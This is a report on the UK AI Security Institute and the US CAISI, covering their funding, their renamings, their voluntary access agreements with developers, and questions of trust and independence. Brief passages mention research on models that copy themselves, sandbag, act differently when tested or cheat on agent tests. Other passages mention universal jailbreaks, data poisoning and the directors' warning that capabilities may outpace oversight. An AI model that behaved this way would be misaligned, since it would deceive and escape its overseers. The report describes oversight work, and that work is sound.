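# The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: security remits, developer trust and independence

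## What the two institutes do and how voluntary model testing works

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the most capable general AI models, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. They try to test models before their public release. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take part voluntarily, and neither institute can require them to submit a model. Both bodies were called "AI Safety Institutes" until 2025, when the British government renamed its institute in February and the US government renamed its own in June. Each now describes its work mainly in terms of national security.

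Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute in November 2023, the month of the first global AI Safety Summit. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described its mission in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

The American body grew out of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. IFP, a Washington think tank, dates its founding to that year, while Nextgov/FCW, in *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), put the launch in February 2024. The body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and went by the name CAISI from June 2025. At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead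 of "artificial intelligence", as TechSpot reported in *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Presumably for that reason, NIST's website now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### Money, staff and legal standing

UK AISI is much larger than its US counterpart. It reports funding of £66m per financial year. DSIT (2026) said in its annual report that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. DSIT has also set aside £240m for the institute in its four-year research budget to 2029–30. That averages £60m a year, so funding looks roughly flat, though the two figures may not cover the same spending.

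Congress gave CAISI $10m for the 2026 fiscal year, out of $55m for NIST's AI work and $1.85bn for NIST as a whole, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress. CAISI also has a $10m loan, covering two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government IT. The appropriation plus half the loan makes about $15m. The AI-policy outlet Transformer used that figure in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in July 2026, which put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. In November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put CAISI's funding at one-eighth of UK AISI's. The AP counted only the $10m appropriation, so the difference does not point to a cut. Both ratios imply a UK AISI budget of $80m to $90m.

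IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84m a year to carry out the tasks the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns it. The White House asked Congress for $27m for 2027.

Neither body has legal powers, and more money would not change that. DSIT wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI relies on the goodwill of developers and that only legislation could change this. The institute therefore has reason to be careful with developers, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. CAISI has no more power than UK AISI. Congress has not written its duties into law, and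 Transformer noted that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to act on its findings.

### The steps of a test

Testing begins with a negotiated document, usually a memorandum of understanding, under which the institute will receive major new models and work with the developer on research into how to measure risks. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the American memoranda as not legally binding. DSIT reported that by March 2026 UK AISI had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

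The developer then decides which parts of a particular model the testers will see, in what form, and how long before release. Much of the argument about trust is about this decision.

Testing combines automated question sets with people trying to break the model. DSIT's original plan covered how models might help malicious users, harms to society such as biased outputs, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. CAISI now has a narrower focus. It leads unclassified evaluations, concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and works with defence, energy and intelligence agencies on testing methods.

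How much testers find depends heavily on effort. They wrap a model in software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, and according to IFP they have to try many set-ups before they see the most a model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. In July 2026 UK AISI warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones can understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The difference in funding between the UK and US bodies therefore probably affects how much each can discover.

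The testers then tell the developer what they broke and suggest repairs. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, told Parliament in March 2026 that UK AISI's testing had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities", in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The feedback is private, but the findings also inform the institute's dealings with national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

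Publication is the last step and is optional. A developer may describe the outside tests in its system card, the document it issues with a new model to report risks and safeguards. An institute may also publish its own account. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report drew on two years of tests but gave aggregated results, as the trade association techUK noted in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Readers could follow the industry's progress but learn little about any one company's model.

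### What a developer can hand over

"Access" covers very different things, from an account that any customer could buy to material that only a few employees ever see.

| What the developer shares | What testers can do with it | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access, as a customer has | Measure what the public can already get from the model | Almost nothing new |
| The finished model before release | Report problems while there is time to fix them | An unannounced product and its abilities |
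| A reduced-safeguard model, with some or all protections removed | Measure the model's full capability, because it no longer refuses | A version that could do real harm if someone stole it |
| Safeguard designs, such as filters and monitoring rules | Attack each layer separately and find the weak one | A guide to getting round the defences |
| Internal reasoning logs | See how the model reached an answer, and whether it cheated | Text that rivals could use to train a competing model |
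| Architecture, training data and the developer's own test results | Judge whether the developer looked hard enough | Trade secrets, and evidence for a future lawsuit or regulator |

Testers need the reduced-safeguard model to estimate the worst case, because it will attempt tasks that an ordinary model might refuse. If an ordinary model refuses to write an attack on a computer network, the tester learns very little about whether it could have written one, and somebody may find a way round the refusal a week after release.

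In 2023, DSIT expected to go beyond attacks on whole systems to "more intensive examinations of individual safeguard components", which require at least some knowledge of how a developer built them. The last row of the table is the most commercially sensitive. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing on the US government's testing plans of June 2026, that participating companies could face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults). It added that a government store of such details could itself attract attackers. A developer that trusts the testers might therefore still worry about how securely the government stores its information.

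### Access before the renamings

Governments had gained a fair amount of access to models before either institute took on a security remit. In 2024 Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British testers shared the result with their American counterparts, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. But press reports that year described some developers as slow to give the UK the early access it expected.

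On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that OpenAI and Anthropic would each give its institute access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The US institute planned to work closely with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies. In late 2024 the two institutes tested models together before release. NIST still lists that work under their old names and lists another joint exercise under their new ones, so the partnership continued after the change of remit.

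The Congressional Research Service observed that the 2024 agreements provided no public transparency about the testing and did not include every frontier developer. Still, by the end of 2024 two leading developers had agreed to give unreleased models to a US institute with "safety" in its name. Anyone who claims that the security remit persuaded developers to grant access therefore has to identify what access it produced that they were not already giving.

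### Trust, and independence from whom

Developer trust is a developer's willingness to share material it is not required to share, expecting that the institute will not leak it, pass it on or use it against the company. DSIT hoped in 2023 that its institute could act as a "trusted intermediary", since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what companies tell each other. But if an institute sends findings to allies and security agencies, developers have to trust all of those recipients too.

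Sharing is only indirect evidence of trust, because companies have other reasons to share. Outside experts find faults at no charge, and some tests need secret knowledge about weapons that only governments hold. Companies may also care which level of government does the testing. When OpenAI signed in August 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important for this to happen "at a national level". California's legislature was considering an AI safety bill that summer. A company might reasonably prefer voluntary federal tests to a binding state law without particularly trusting the federal testers.

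Perceived independence is whether outsiders believe that an institute's findings are free of pressure. That pressure could come from developers, ministers or security agencies, and the reasons for doubt differ for each.

The obvious worry with developers is that a company may not give its next model to a tester who embarrasses it. Staff also move between developers and the institutes. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Governments would probably struggle to find people with the skills elsewhere. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money, which could suggest that it respects the testers or that they cause it little trouble.

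Independence from ministers depends partly on an institute's formal place in government. DSIT lists two of its parts as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and the Regulatory Horizons Council, but not UK AISI. In September 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung would be both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). That November, the institute's directors wrote directly to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Such close ties give the institute influence but make its independence harder to demonstrate. In the US, two former officials told the Associated Press in November 2026 that the government had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White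 House office. Some critics feared that politics or deference to industry would alter the centre's findings. Others thought the arrangement might bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding.

Security agencies present a different problem. Their knowledge is a large part of what makes government testing valuable, but outsiders cannot check results that rest on classified information, or tell whether an agency wants a weakness fixed or would prefer to use it. UK AISI's advisory board includes national security figures, and an earlier interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Private feedback reassures developers but creates a similar problem, because nobody else sees the evidence they would need to judge whether the testers were tough.

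### Why cause is hard to establish

If a developer gives UK AISI deeper access in 2026 than it did in 2024, the security remit may be the reason. But it could also be because the institute hired better people, the new model frightened the developer's staff, or ministers asked for it.

The documents that might answer the question are not public. In August 2024 NIST declined to release its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, citing "commercial sensitivities". In May 2026 the Commerce Department said it had renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Neither version has been published, so outsiders cannot compare the terms. There is also no public log of which model went to which institute, when, or in what form.

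The remaining evidence comes from system cards, which developers write themselves. Transformer looked at the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and found that the companies credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is useful evidence that the companies valued the British testers' work. It is weaker evidence about trust in CAISI, whose staff may have had less money, less time or a narrower job, or may have reported vulnerabilities that the companies chose not to publish.

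Timing does not help much either, because the governments and the models changed over the same period. President Trump rescinded the Biden order behind the US institute in January 2025, five months before the renaming, so the new remit came with a new administration and its view of regulation. In Britain, Keir Starmer's Labour government replaced Sunak's Conservative one in July 2024, seven months before it renamed the institute, and by September 2026 Andy Burnham was prime minister. The models also improved. IFP described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a significant jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. A company with such a model has good reason to call in government cyber experts, whatever their institute is called.

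The two countries are hard to compare, even though the renamings came only four months apart, because the same few American companies supply models to both institutes and the US government can affect what UK AISI receives. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. UK AISI had held its security remit for more than a year and a half by then, so a change of remit cannot explain the interruption.

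## The UK institute's change of name in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's press release of the same day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes like fraud and child sexual abuse. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

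The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which was to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team's remit included the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. Earlier that month, the government had said it would outlaw the possession of AI tools optimised for making such images. Kyle also wanted the institute to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation; the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR); and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ.

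Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models, open or closed, wherever they came from. Anyone can download an open model, so the institute needs nobody's permission to test one. Kyle's instruction shows how directly a minister could set the institute's priorities. He cited a clear rise, over the previous 18 months, in the AI abilities that matter most to national security.

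Near the end of the letter, Kyle added that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Loss of human control had been one of the institute's main concerns under its old name, and Kyle's paragraph kept it within the security remit.

### Did the work change?

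On the day of the announcement, Kyle said, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Kyle (2025) repeated the point in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament of 24 February, writing that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". His letter to Onwurah gives this some support, since he described the collaboration with Dstl in the present tense, as something the institute's scientists were already doing.

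Kyle is less convincing on bias. He told Parliament that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" bias or free speech, which may well have been true before the renaming too, but the institute did have some work on bias that it could lose. DSIT's original plan had included tests for biased outputs. In the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) pointed out that the institute had also taken up the manipulation of public opinion, and bias in AI systems used for transport or emergency services. Rishi Sunak's government had given it those tasks, and it had invited researchers to apply for grants on them.

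The institute also edited its website. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* quotes a comparison by Politico, which found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" and that references to "unequal outcomes" and to harm to "individual welfare" had gone. The institute had also stopped giving "public accountability" as a reason for evaluating models and wrote instead about keeping the public "safe and secure". Website edits are weak evidence of what researchers do, but this last one bears on independence, because testers can't hold a company publicly to account without publishing something, whereas they might keep people safe by talking only to the company and to ministers.

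*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by Adam Beaumont, the institute's director by that time, is the best source on what the researchers did. It describes a set of tests for early signs that a model can copy itself, methods for detecting sandbagging (when a model hides how capable it is during a test), and a study in *Science* of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants. Manipulating public opinion was one of the "societal" risks on Meyer's list, so the institute had not dropped all of them.

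The persuasion study is weaker evidence than it looks, since a project of that size may well have started before the renaming. The institute's research partnership with Google DeepMind, launched in November 2025, is stronger evidence. It covers AI's impact on economic activity and "socio-affective alignment" (roughly, how AI systems affect their users' emotions and relationships). The institute took on those subjects nine months after Kyle's speech, and neither is a security matter in any ordinary sense. In May 2026 Beaumont told a reporter that "a lot of people in this building" were looking at questions such as political persuasion and AI's mimicry of human behaviour, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute was also studying whether models notice they are being tested and act differently.

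Beaumont himself wrote that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's "won't change". None of the ten headings in his review concerns bias or the criminal misuse team, though that team was the main addition to the organisation in February. The change in the work therefore seems real but fairly small. The institute stopped working on bias and inequality, started working on crime, and continued most of its other work.

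### Risks from the models themselves

The institute continued to cover the risk of losing control of AI after the change of name, contrary to Meyer's claim that it "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said when the name changed that the institute still took seriously the problem of keeping control of "AGI-like systems", meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. In *AI Security Institute*, a written parliamentary answer from October 2025, Lloyd (2025), a government minister in the House of Lords, included "risks from autonomous systems" in the institute's remit, along with cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse.

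The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, made the strongest statement on 29 November 2026, in a four-page letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Reuters quoted the passage in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, published by The Straits Times (2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives further extracts. The directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

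The directors were most worried about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, explains how more capable AI can do more research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. If this process eventually continues without people, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. The directors thought that development could speed up while people became less able to monitor the systems. Though "highly uncertain", they believed that capabilities could advance faster than oversight on the current course.

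This subject is far removed from fraud and chemical weapons, and to study it the institute needs more from developers than a finished model to test. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Faisal. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Both figures come from the companies themselves. To check them, the institute would presumably have to see how the companies work internally, which is harder to arrange than access to an unreleased model.

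The letter is reasonable evidence that the institute isn't afraid to criticise developers, since its directors said in public that the industry cannot yet make its products reliably safe. It is weaker evidence of independence from ministers. Burnham's office published the letter on 30 November, and he cited it to a parliamentary committee the same day while arguing for an international agreement on AI, which he hopes to secure when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Because the warning helped his case, it is a weaker test of the institute's independence than a warning he didn't want would be.

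The letter also doesn't show that Kyle's paragraph about the models themselves was a firm commitment in February 2025. AI improved a great deal in the 21 months between the two, and the prime minister and the institute's directors changed. But the institute's work on self-replication and sandbagging in 2025 covers much of that period, and it suggests that the institute never stopped studying the problem.

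### A clearer label or a narrower institute

Hogarth argued for continuity, saying, "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Transformer went further and called the change "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks". It said that campaigners had pressed the government in 2023 to include bias and ethics in "AI safety", and that combining the issues then made progress harder, because US Republicans would reject a whole package over the one part they disliked. Dropping bias left the institute with the dangers its founders had cared about most.

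Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, criticised the change. He told Meyer that a "more pared back approach" could leave unaddressed a whole range of harms to people and society that the government had promised to tackle through the institute. A year later, Lord Chris Holmes listed the new name among developments "not helpful" for public trust in his *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), but he offered no evidence that the public had noticed the change.

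Although they are in opposite camps, Transformer and Meyer both thought the British government was trying to please Donald Trump, who had returned to office the month before. That same week Britain had joined the US in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Both camps also accept that the institute dropped bias from its agenda and kept weapons and cyber-attacks. They disagree mostly about whether a government institute for testing frontier models should deal with bias at all, which comparing research agendas cannot settle.

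Birtwistle asked who would do the work instead. Meyer asked the government who might now monitor bias, and had received no reply by the time he published. Kyle answered on 24 February, in both the letter and the statement. He said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, the methods organisations use to check that they are adopting AI responsibly. This was only a partial answer, because neither programme, as Kyle described them, would examine a frontier model before release. The government still had plans to reduce bias in how people use AI, but it no longer had anyone looking for bias in the newest models.

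Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at AI Now, an American research institute that is often critical of the industry, had a different complaint. She took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. She argued that such systems are themselves a security risk because they have cyber vulnerabilities and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data they learned in training. She welcomed hints that the UK institute might investigate this, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to the systems being declared safe before they were ready. Proper evaluation, she wrote, "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

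The government doesn't appear to have replied to her directly. Kyle's account of Dstl's role comes closest to an answer, and it doesn't fit her reading very well. Dstl's scientists were to help assess "dual-use" capabilities, those with both civilian and military applications. They would therefore be examining what a model might enable an attacker to do, and Kyle wrote nothing about approving AI for the armed forces. The institute doesn't certify anything as safe, but a supplier could still tell a defence ministry that the institute had tested its model, and the ministry might take that for approval. Her point about industry partnerships is stronger, because the government announced one in the same press release.

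### The partnership with Anthropic

The agreement with Anthropic was about economic growth. A new Sovereign AI unit in the government would work with the company on ways to use AI in public services and scientific research. According to Meyer, the government would also use Anthropic's Economic Index, in which the company infers how people use AI across the economy from anonymised conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The announcement mentioned no financial terms. The deal was not exclusive, and the government said it would seek similar ones with other leading AI companies.

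Ministers could have renamed the institute without signing the agreement with Anthropic, and vice versa. But the agreement gave the government a stake in Anthropic's success while part of the government was testing Anthropic's models. If the testers found something alarming in Claude, they would embarrass a company that their own department hoped would improve public services.

The government's agreements with developers linked its roles of promoting AI and testing it. Beaumont wrote that the government's broader memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, "all include commitments to work with AISI", so the developers' promise to cooperate with testers was part of a wider agreement. From August 2025 both roles also came under one official, Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director and DSIT's interim director general for AI. The UK government's *Interim Director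 General, Artificial Intelligence* lists his responsibilities as "AI opportunities" and the AI Security Institute.

Such a bargain can also help testers. A company that wants government business has a reason to keep its promises to the government's institute.

No published finding suggests that the institute treated Anthropic leniently. According to Beaumont, its attacks on Anthropic's and OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025 revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. These are techniques that get round a model's refusals on a wide range of questions. In the same year, the institute and Anthropic ran a joint study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Attacking a company's defences while doing research with its staff is probably a good way to learn how its models work, but it is not what Khlaaf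 meant by insulation.

Burnham's government broke up DSIT in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) describes how other departments would take over DSIT's functions, and Computer Weekly reported that the institute was moving to the Cabinet Office along with Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The government said that AI called for a strategic approach "from the centre". Leaving a department responsible for technology and growth may ease concerns that those goals influence the institute's work, but moving closer to the prime minister may increase concerns about political influence.

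### The directors

Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, succeeded Ilott as interim director in September 2025. The public learned of the appointment the following month from Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and the institute confirmed it after Transformer asked. This was a poor way to introduce a director from an intelligence agency, because the institute needs outsiders to trust it.

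Transformer expected Beaumont to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies and thought that his arrival "appears to cement" its focus on national security. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, read it as a step towards security and defence "and away from safety". The institute's research doesn't support the claim of a move away from safety, since its studies of persuasion and test awareness were still going on in May 2026. Beaumont had been there only a few months when he reviewed 2025, so he deserves little credit or blame for that year's work. In his first public statement he spoke of building evidence that would let the government act "with proportion and confidence", a general aim that any director of the institute could have stated.

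Beaumont stayed for less than a year. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported in August 2026 that he was returning to GCHQ, that Henry de Zoete would be director and that Nate Burnikell would be chief strategy officer. A director who is returning to an intelligence agency has some reason to stay on good terms with it. Outsiders could not tell whether this ever affected his decisions.

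Both of the new men were involved in the institute's beginnings. De Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser until July 2024, and in that job he led the work on the first AI safety summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell was head of safety in the taskforce that became the institute in 2023, and later helped to run its research unit, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Their appointments are probably weak evidence of a return to safety, as Beaumont's was of a drift away from it, because institutes hire whoever is available and willing, and the remit stayed the same under all three directors.

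Their ties to politicians and the industry are easier to document. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, describes de Zoete as a former Conservative adviser who was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. In March 2026, five months before he took charge of testing AI companies' models, the Labour government made him its part-time adviser on AI and investment. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. In August 2025 Keir Starmer also made her his AI adviser, a role in which she reported to him and Kyle. She divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Markson (2025), in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

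### What developers said

No developer seems to have said publicly that the new name, the defence and intelligence links or the change of directors had changed how much it shared with the institute. The only developer comment accompanying the announcement came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Most of it was about Claude's possible uses in government, but he also said that Anthropic would "continue to work closely" with the institute to research and evaluate AI capabilities. "Continue" suggests that he saw no break, but he was unlikely to complain in a press release that also announced his own company's deal.

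At the end of 2025, Beaumont wrote that developers kept working with the institute because its tests were "rigorous, reproducible and grounded in real‑world risk". He did not mention the security remit as a reason. As director, he was praising his own staff, but the vulnerabilities they found make his explanation plausible.

The institute's access to models was patchy before the renaming. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee called on the next government to name any company that had refused, and it considered refusal a breach of what companies had agreed at the 2023 summit. If access improved afterwards, one reason may be that companies feared the consequences of refusing.

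In the week before his Munich speech, Kyle told The Times that Labour still intended to pass a law requiring the leading developers to submit their models for testing, and that he was confident Trump would not object, as Transformer reported. A company that expected such a law had good reason to cooperate early and on friendly terms. The threat had faded by October 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions and Lloyd replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

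## The US institute's change of name in June 2025 and the rewritten agreements

Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025, less than four months after Peter Kyle renamed the British institute. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He also promised that the new center would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". He didn't say which standards he believed had limited innovators. The institute had never had the power to regulate, so he may have been thinking of Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump had rescinded in January.

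Five days before the change, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. That same week Lutnick told an awards ceremony, "You want a place to go" to ask "Is this a safe model?", and added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. If the final plan resembled the draft, officials dropped "safety" late, after settling most of the agency's tasks, and the new name would be a poor guide to its work.

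### The tasks on Lutnick's list

The Commerce Department gave the center one general role, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI, and set out six tasks under it. For developers this is mostly a convenience, since a company with a worrying model would otherwise have to find the right people in several departments. It also means that companies' models, and presumably their complaints, reach the rest of government through one office.

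Most of the list concerns security. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security. It would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A tester can demonstrate a cyber risk by having a model break into a practice network. Demonstrating in advance that a future model will escape its developer's control is much harder. Lutnick included nothing like Kyle's paragraph about risks from the models themselves, though the words "such as" leave room for other subjects. By November 2026 NIST's web page for the centre featured a research post about cheating in tests of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own).

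CAISI also had to examine adversaries' AI for security flaws, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors, hidden features that let an outsider enter or control a system. It can do this without the company's consent if the model is open. It later published reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Its security tasks also included writing guidelines on securing AI systems and working with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on tests and testing methods.

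Other parts of the list are commercial. CAISI was to help industry develop voluntary standards, secure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards", and represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Opposing foreign regulation helps American companies sell their products, but it doesn't protect anyone from hackers or chemical weapons. The British government also wanted to promote AI, but it gave much of that work to its separate Sovereign AI unit.

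Lutnick wanted CAISI to assess how capable American and rival systems were, how widely people were adopting foreign AI, and how the international competition stood. This task belongs in both groups because the findings would be useful to defence planners and sales departments.

In November 2026, after the centre's second renaming, NIST was still publishing almost the same list of six tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

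### Promoting an industry and judging it

Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American AI. One body can do both up to a point, because buyers like to know that someone competent has examined a product, and an industry therefore gains from having a demanding tester. Lutnick seems to have had this in mind when he imagined people asking whether a model was safe. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, told CIO Dive that the continued emphasis on voluntary testing would help innovation and national security.

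This works as long as the findings are reassuring. Suppose CAISI discovers that an American model gives real help with a biological weapon and that the developer's filters don't stop it. If CAISI publishes the finding, a European regulator could cite it to support the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to oppose. Telling only the developer may well be safest, because the company can fix the fault before anyone exploits it. But outsiders could not tell whether CAISI had kept quiet to protect security or to protect the company. Lutnick did not say which duty should come first.

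The Associated Press story carried by ABC News contrasted AI testing with car safety. The US highway safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. CAISI also runs tests, but it sets no binding standards and is not required to share its findings.

The commercial tasks also complicate CAISI's comparisons between countries. Lutnick's department mentioned finding vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", but only adversaries' systems have to be searched for foreign influence. Because CAISI also has the job of helping American technology to dominate, a sceptical reader may doubt its results when it ranks a Chinese model below American rivals. The measurements may still be right, and other researchers can at least repeat them if the model is open.

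In an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards speed and competitiveness. He describes Lutnick's language accurately but is less convincing about the centre's work, because most of its six tasks involve security at least in part. Axios observed in May 2026 that the centre had continued to test models, although people had expected it to move from AI safety to AI acceleration. Carvao is more convincing about accountability, since none of the tasks requires CAISI to publish its test results.

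### What NIST told its research partners

The administration began changing the institute's vocabulary before it changed the name. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had told outside researchers to drop the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The report concerned the AI Safety Institute Consortium, about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that worked with NIST on ways to measure AI. Early that month, NIST had sent members a new version of the cooperative research agreement they sign.

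Later accounts disagree about how much NIST had asked for. According to the trade magazine B&T, which credits Wired, the three phrases disappeared from the skills that NIST expected of members. Biometric Update wrote that NIST had instructed partner scientists to remove the phrases from their objectives. B&T describes a much milder change, and its version seems safer to accept. B&T adds that earlier agreements had encouraged members to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new agreement asked them to reduce "ideological biases" and no longer mentioned tools for tracking misinformation.

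*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported in April that Trump's directive against "ideological bias" in AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and their partners. In July the White House publicly told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI.

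The episode shows the administration using contracts to pass its priorities to outside partners three months before Lutnick announced the institute's new name. It later did the same with the developers. The episode is weak evidence about developer trust, because the consortium agreement covered joint research on measurement, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave access to unreleased models under their own memoranda.

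FedScoop wrote in 2026 that it was unclear what the consortium had been doing since its foundation. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, added the promotion of US-developed AI to its aims, and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST also said that it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. The group must therefore have stopped at some point, which is odd because those risks were among the three that Lutnick had singled out a year earlier.

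Some work on bias and misinformation remains. One of the six new groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, works with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder. The group aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

### The instructions in the AI Action Plan

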